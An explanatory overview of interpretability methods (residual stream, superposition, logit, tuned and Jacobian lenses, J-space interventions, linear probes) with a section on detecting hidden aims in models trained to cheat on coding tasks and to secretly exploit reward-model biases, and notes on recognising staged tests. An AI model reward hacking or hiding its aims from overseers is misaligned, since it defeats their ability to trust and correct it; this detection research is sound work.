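# Core methods and terms for interpreting the internal activations of neural networks

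## Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make a prediction, the network computes a very large quantity of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model can print them, but they have no labels to show which ones relate to grammar, the subject of the text or the coming answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to supply those labels, and its branch mechanistic interpretability also tries to recover the procedure the network carries out with these numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this task to working back from a compiled program to readable source code, and hoped it would explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps help to anticipate those of future models.

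Some methods only read activations. Others change them while the model runs, or split them into parts that a person can name. All of them depend on a few facts about the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### From tokens to logits

Given the text "The day after Monday is", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the five words can be one token. The model processes all five positions at once and predicts the next token at each one. This example focuses on the last position, "is", where a good prediction would be "Tuesday".

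The embedding step looks up each token in a table and replaces it with the list of numbers, or vector, stored there. These vectors have the same length throughout a given model, ranging from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point, the vector at "is" is the same as it would be in any other sentence, apart from any information about position.

A stack of layers then processes these vectors. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part.

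Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a share to that position and to each earlier one, and the shares add up to 1. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the shares, and multiplies the sum by a second matrix to produce its output at the given position. A head at "is" that assigns most of the total to "Monday" will therefore bring information about the day to "is", where the model uses it. The shares determine where the information comes from and the two matrices determine what the head carries over, so researchers can study them separately.

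The MLP processes each position separately, using only the vector at that position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, called neurons, that is typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix returns the result to the original length. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Information about the "six" reaches the last position at around layer 15, and the MLP of layer 18 combines it with the month.

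After the last layer, the unembedding step compares the final vector at "is" with a set of unembedding vectors, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "Tuesday" has a logit of 6 and "Friday" has a logit of 3, then "Tuesday" is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

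The embedding table and all the matrices consist of weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Activations are computed separately for each input. Replacing "Monday" with "Friday" changes the activations at that position and at "is", but not those at "The day after", because attention does not draw on later positions.

### The residual stream

A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it:

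h_next = h + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the vector before the layer, and the MLP computes its output from h plus the attention output. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of every attention head and MLP in all layers.

Later layers can read what earlier ones wrote because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and holds (1, 0) at "is". An attention head in layer 5 adds (0, 2), where the second number stands for "Monday". Layer 9 adds (3, 0) for some other purpose, and the stream is now (4, 2). A head in layer 20 that reads only the second number still gets 2, and none of the fourteen layers in between had to pass it on. The information stays until some layer cancels it by adding (0, −2). The 2021 paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do this.

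The residual stream has limited room, though. If each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, then at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many.

Elhage and colleagues developed this account using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They left out layer normalisation, which rescales what each part reads from the stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, still describes the stream of a present-day model as a shared memory for all layers. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token is at the position, and by the last layer the unembedding can turn it directly into a prediction.

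The example used the second number to stand for "Monday" only for convenience. If we rotated the whole space of the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry of the stream to mean something by itself. Rotation preserves the relations between vectors, so researchers look for meaningful directions.

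### Measuring along a direction

The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions as in ten thousand. Let the activation be h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction d = (1, 0), which has length 1.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the dot product of h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Because d has length 1, this is also the projection of h on d, which is how far h extends in that direction. If d were replaced by a longer vector such as (2, 0), the dot product would be 6, and dividing by that vector's length of 2 would give the same projection of 3.

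Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths, which here gives 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite vectors. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles its projection onto d but leaves the cosine similarity unchanged. We therefore need the projection to judge how strongly a concept is present, while cosine similarity is useful for checking whether two directions are nearly the same.

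Adding 2 × d to h gives (5, 4). This raises the projection on d from 3 to 5 and leaves the projection on (0, 1), which is at right angles to d, at 4. We can therefore increase the projection on one direction without changing the projection on another, as long as the two directions are at right angles.

Logits are also dot products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a token's probability is proportional to e raised to the dot product of the context's final vector and the token's unembedding vector. If the final vector is (2, 1), an unembedding vector of (3, 0) for "Tuesday" gives the logit of 6 used above, and one of (1, 1) for "Friday" gives the logit of 3.

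### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An early sign came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen", though this result has caveats. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work on large language models by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of places and dates, and by Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

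*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that activations decompose into features, which are properties that make sense independently of one another. The second is that each feature has a direction, so that features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The network can still compute the strengths from the text in a highly nonlinear way. The paper's main argument for expecting features to be stored as directions is that each layer begins with a linear step, so a neuron can pick up such a feature immediately, whereas a feature stored in some other way would take several layers to extract. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different reason, proving for a simplified mathematical model of language with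 hidden concepts that linear structure follows from learning next-token probabilities, whatever the architecture.

People sometimes mean different things by the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. In the strongest version in circulation, every concept corresponds to a single line, but findings on how models represent the days of the week have cast doubt on this version.

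Placing the days of the week on a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days furthest apart, even though they are adjacent in the week. A circle keeps all neighbouring days next to each other but needs two numbers per day, cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day number k. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles, in calendar order, for days and months in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. They counted a circle as one feature only if no rotation could split it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. In practice, they had to relax this strict test into a matter of degree.

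Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circle affects the models' answers. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, the two models answered 125 and 143 correctly. The researchers then took the activation at the day's token, moved its position on the circle to that of another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day.

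The claim that each concept corresponds to a single direction is therefore too strong, at least for these concepts. A weaker version still holds, because the circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues make the same point. They did not find many more such cases, and they did not know whether few exist or their search missed them.

Points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle could represent times such as Monday evening, but the evidence for this is weak. Engels and colleagues saw some support for it in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" sat a little closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated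 to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then pushed the activation halfway to a neighbouring day and had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. These results suggest that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. However, they cover only one concept, which has seven distinct values to begin with, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might well give different results.

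### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The residual stream has no preferred axes, but an MLP's hidden layer does, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Some neurons stand for one feature, such as the neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues judged in 2022 that single-feature neurons were rare in large language models, but other researchers have since disputed this.

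Superposition is their explanation for the mixture. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot give each one an axis of its own, and must let the directions overlap. The smallest case with some symmetry has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Taking the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction and then applying a ReLU reads the feature back.

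| Features present | Activation | Dot products with W₁, W₂, W₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the overlap produces negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the feature is read exactly. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together. It also produces polysemantic neurons. For example, a neuron that measures the activation along (−1, 0) rises by 0.5 for the second feature and by 0.5 for the third, so we can't tell from its value which of the two is present.

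In many dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than 0.5. An n-dimensional space can contain only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

To find out when networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress a list of features x and then reconstruct it. The network computes h = Wx, where h has fewer numbers than x, and then the reconstruction ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. The columns of W are the feature directions. The researchers controlled how much each feature counted toward the score and how sparse it was, meaning how often it was zero.

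A network with two dimensions stored more of its five features as they became sparser. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

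The paper attributes this to two opposing terms in the training objective. Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but its overlap with the other features raises their error, and this increase grows with the square of the dot product. In a purely linear network, the overlap always adds at least as much error as representing the extra feature removes. With a ReLU, negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, as in the first row of the table. This happens more often when features are sparser.

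With two features and one dimension, the network either keeps only the more important feature or stores both in opposite directions. At certain points, a small change in sparsity or relative importance switches it abruptly from one solution to the other. In larger runs, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The fraction of a dimension each feature gets is the squared length of its direction divided by the sum of the squared projections of all directions, including its own, onto it. In a triangle, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three features together take up the two dimensions of the plane.

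Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model, and said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Later work has kept the toy model and varied the conditions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that more frequent features are represented better, and that nearly every feature's direction has a length close to either 1 or 0, so the feature is either represented or left out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and still finds a regime in which the network stores some of them in overlapping directions and does not store others.

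A larger correction concerns features that tend to occur together. The 2022 paper tried a few simple cases, but its main account treats overlap as noise that the network must keep low. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features were 10,000 common words from Wikipedia, each marked as present or absent in a passage. "Christmas" is likely to occur where "December" does, so an overlap between their directions helps the network restore both. When the middle layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters and the twelve months formed a circle.

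If superposition is common in language models, studying neurons one at a time will miss much of what the models represent. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split activations back into feature directions, are meant to address this problem.

### Observing an activation and changing it

Prieto and colleagues' network does no calendar arithmetic, but it has a circle of months because of which words occur together in Wikipedia. GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday arithmetic questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. A circle in the activations is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it to calculate.

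Observing an activation shows what information could be read from it. Finding out what the model uses requires changing the activation and observing the output. If increasing the activation along a concept's direction changes the answer accordingly, later layers depend on that direction in some way. If the answer doesn't change, the information may be an unused by-product, or the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

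Feucht and colleagues found that observing activations in Llama-3.1-8B and intervening on them can give diverging evidence about the same calculation. The months form a circle in the activations, which suggests that the model computes "six months after August" by rotating half a turn. They searched for small subspaces of the residual stream at the last position whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give "December". These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, which places the calculation in that MLP. Yet they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

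Layer 18 produces an ordinary sum. Putting the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Conversely, putting the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or occasionally 114. Across the month questions, over 60% of these transfers into addition prompts gave the expected sum, counting answers that were 100 too high as correct, and none made the model name a month. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

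This need not contradict Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the token for the month or day, and in slightly different models. The circle at that token may carry the month to later layers, while the model computes the sum elsewhere and in another format. But the result does show that an intervention tests only whether the changed part of the activation matters at that position and layer.

The result of an intervention can depend on the layer alone. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations smoothly around the weekday circle at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output, the model's predictions also changed smoothly. At layer 2, the same movement changed the predictions little near each day and switched them rapidly between days. The result can also depend on the size of the change. Feucht and colleagues could steer answers by rewriting the sum at layer 18, but only by scaling the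 new values up to ten times their natural size. They took this as a sign that the features they had found may not fully control the later computation.

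## Reading intermediate layers as words with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A language model unembeds only the vector from its last layer. Researchers can also unembed the vector from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of words for that layer. They call such a method a lens, and the main lenses differ in what they do to the vector before unembedding it.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the residual stream h at some layer and applies the model's own final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U:

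logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. The method needs no training because both steps are already part of the model.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, Google's open 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15, the top tokens are at first generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" join the top tokens, followed by "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is not in the prompt and would make a poor next word, so the lens has revealed an intermediate step toward the answer.

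In early layers, the logit lens's word lists are often gibberish, because a later layer can read a concept along one direction and write it along another. Suppose a model stores "spider" along (0, 1) at layer 10, and layer 20 reads this and adds (1, 0), the unembedding vector for "spider". At layer 10, the dot product of the stream with that unembedding vector is zero, so the logit lens misses "spider" even though the model already represents it.

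A matrix that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) would correct the reading at layer 10. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both insert such a matrix at each layer, but they obtain it differently.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the vector h with Ah + b before the unembedding. Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b, trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

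This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's output, but it can hide the steps that lead there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before the 58% point.

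Gurnee and colleagues found that A left the vector almost unchanged in about the first third of the layers. In those layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b, which is the same for every text.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with their own method, the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens agreed best with the model's final prediction at every depth, while the Jacobian lens agreed worst through most of the network. The choice between them depends on the purpose, and the tuned lens is better for finding how early the output becomes predictable.

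### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a matrix that measures how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect the final vector after the remaining layers run. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the stream is changed. This square table of rates is called the Jacobian matrix. In practice, it is computed with calculus instead of by trying each change.

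Because attention carries information forward, a change at position t can affect the final vectors at t and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

readout(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

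The softmax turns logits into probabilities. If J left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a direction's general effect on what the model is likely to say with its effect in that context. For example, strengthening a "spider" direction might raise the logit of "spider" by 0.5 on each of 1,000 prompts, but raise the logit of "eight" by 2 on only the one prompt that asks about legs. The average effects are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.002 for "eight", so averaging keeps the general effect and almost removes the effect specific to one prompt. Even an average over 10 prompts gave better readouts than the logit and tuned lenses.

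Each row of the matrix W_U J, called a lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's lens vector.

On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appears at layer 21 with the J-lens and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appears with the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more broadly on six sets of prompts, where each prompt required an intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions but substantial for translation, rhyme and the order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and revealed almost nothing on the rhyming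 prompts, where the researchers took the reading at a line break.

### Counting to five

The researchers introduce the J-lens with an example in which Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." and simply counts to five. While it counts, the readouts contain words about the task, including "counting", "halfway" and "done", and words such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the readouts instead show the next token the model will produce.

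"Halfway" and "done" are the more informative words because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output and they track progress through the count. The words about consciousness are weaker evidence of anything like introspection because the prompt mentions introspection. In related experiments, mentioning a concept could make it appear in the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it.

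In an experiment that separates the hidden task from the visible one more clearly, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In experiments of this kind, the target concepts almost never appeared without any instruction.

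They also told the model not to think about a given concept while it copied a sentence. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept still reached the top five words in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

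Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude seems to notice its own failure. The paper is more cautious, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so there are more lens vectors than dimensions, and the same activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be written this way.

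For example, 3 × v_spider + 1 × v_legs lies in the J-space, where each v is the lens vector for that word. Unlike the plane that holds the circle of weekdays, the J-space is not a flat subspace, because adding two of its points can give a weighted sum of 50 lens vectors, which may lie outside it. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

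The limit of 25 comes from reconstructing an activation by adding lens vectors one at a time until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% more of the variation in activations than the same number of random directions, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

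### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two lens vectors in an activation. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and changes nothing outside the plane of those two vectors. The swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

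Across 50 two-step factual prompts like this one, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8", and that the swap doesn't work only because the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer.

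A concept can also be represented without a lens vector. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers took the average activation on texts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space component, which usually explained 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the intended answer |
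|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The small J-space component therefore has most of the effect on the answer. The last row also shows that the remainder affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space component in later layers.

The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active before the swap, so the model may represent those concepts along other directions.

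Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question that followed. The model answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in it. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout during all these tasks, including the continuation, where the model did not rely on it.

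### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's active contents at once. They set the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active lens vectors to zero at every position across a band of layers. They left alone any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

When the intervention covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. The altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on school-level maths problems fell far less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced ones it would otherwise have kept in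 the J-space.

The researchers conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and routine processing does not. But some of the affected tasks also require long answers, in which small errors can build up. The Spanish experiment is cleaner evidence for the distinction because it uses the same passage and the same swap throughout.

Nearly all these results come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for the method. It also commissioned *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

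### Two models trained to misbehave

If a model reasons with words it doesn't output, the lens might reveal aims the model doesn't state. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained one of the models on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and finally went through safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. They made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked in the top ten at that token. Almost none did for a comparison model without the special training. Many did for the misbehaving model, although nothing in the requests suggested deceit. When the misbehaving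 model was given requests unrelated to coding, no such words appeared in the top ten, which fits with its misbehaviour being specific to code.

The researchers describe this as a sign of deceptive intent, but the words could partly reflect what the model had read about. They were already common after it had trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning on coding made them more frequent and safety training made them less so, which suggests that they also track the behaviour to some extent.

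Marks and colleagues had trained the other model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. At the start of its responses, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the model trained to exploit the biases.

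In both cases, the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and which words would indicate it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "bias" among many ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and realise that it mattered. The lens has also shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading a staged test.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that can be written as a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Gurnee and colleagues have tried building vectors for longer phrases, but think their methods could be better. The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has connected the number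 to the animal. Methods that describe an activation in full sentences can express such relations, but they take more compute and their descriptions may include made-up details.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts that can be expressed in words, or it may represent them in a format the lens can't read. J is also a linear approximation averaged over many texts, while the layers it approximates are nonlinear and their effects depend on the specific text. Even in the middle layers, the researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

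An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. The model may represent the aim in a way that no single word captures, or pursuing the aim may have become so routine that it bypasses the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, for uses such as speech or planning.

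In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop global workspace theory, and Anthropic invited them to write the commentary. They point to the swaps that change several kinds of answer, and to the tasks the model can still do without the J-space. But they also found important differences from the brain. Some of their questions led Gurnee and colleagues to run further experiments.

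The researchers tested for ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the workspace in the brain, by blending the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles ignition, but it is not specific to the J-space, because the activation as a whole switched this way. The J-space component differed only in that its switch became sharp somewhat sooner.

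Another concern was that 25 active words seemed like a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. The researchers had the model read long lists of words and counted how many were in the top 25 of the readout at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present across the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all were present after the model had read only a few, including words it had not yet reached. The 25 words therefore include many that belong to one idea, and the number of separate ideas is much smaller. Dehaene and Naccache are still unsure whether the model's capacity limits resemble human ones.

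They also suggested testing whether the J-space helps the model hold back an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They then told it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's lens vector from early in the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when told to name something else, it named the concept anyway about five times as often. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to produce the word under either instruction, so the same word's lens vector can play different roles at different depths.

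Other differences come from the architecture. Feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace, whereas information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers until the model produces a token and receives it as input. The brain's workspace may also have dedicated neurons, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model represents.

In the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest, for which they find strong evidence, is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single connected system, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this system also links specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires.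 Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

The evidence for a single connected system is mixed. The next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads are especially good at copying them between positions. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's success rate at naming a concept they had added to its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions because they have large effects on later output, so some of this influence is expected. Different words could also become available through separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing.

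None of these experiments measures whether a model has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain about it. Dehaene and Naccache see less of a gap between what the experiments measure and subjective experience, because in their theory being conscious of something means that the information has entered the workspace.

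## Linear probes and a deception detector for Llama 3.3

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes in an activation and produces a score. Researchers can train it to look for any property they have labelled examples of, such as whether an answer is deceptive or whether the model recognises its situation as a test, whereas the Jacobian lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016, when they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks.

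### Fitting a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on examples with and without the property and saves the activation h for each one at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a single number b, called the bias, in the formula

score = w · h + b

so that the score is positive for examples with the property and negative for the rest. The language model's own weights do not change.

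The simplest way to get w is the difference of means. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1) for examples with the property and (1, 1) for examples without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages, (2, 1), has a dot product of 4 with w, so the threshold is 4. This is the same as setting b to −4. A new activation of (2.5, 4) has a dot product of 5 with w, so the probe classifies it as positive. Its second number has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

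Logistic regression instead adjusts w and b to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible, where the probability of a positive label is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Unlike the difference of means, it accounts for how the examples spread around their averages. Suppose an unrelated quantity n is added to both numbers, so that positive examples are (3 + n, 1 + n) and negative ones are (1 + n, 1 + n). When n is −1.5, a positive example is (1.5, −0.5). Its dot product with (2, 0) is 3, so the difference of means wrongly labels it negative. Logistic regression can find the weights (1, −1), which cancel n and give 2 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one.

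This flexibility can lead logistic regression to fit accidental differences between the two groups, because real activations have thousands of numbers and a training set may have only a few hundred examples. Researchers usually limit this by adding a penalty on large weights.

### A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe and reuse this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

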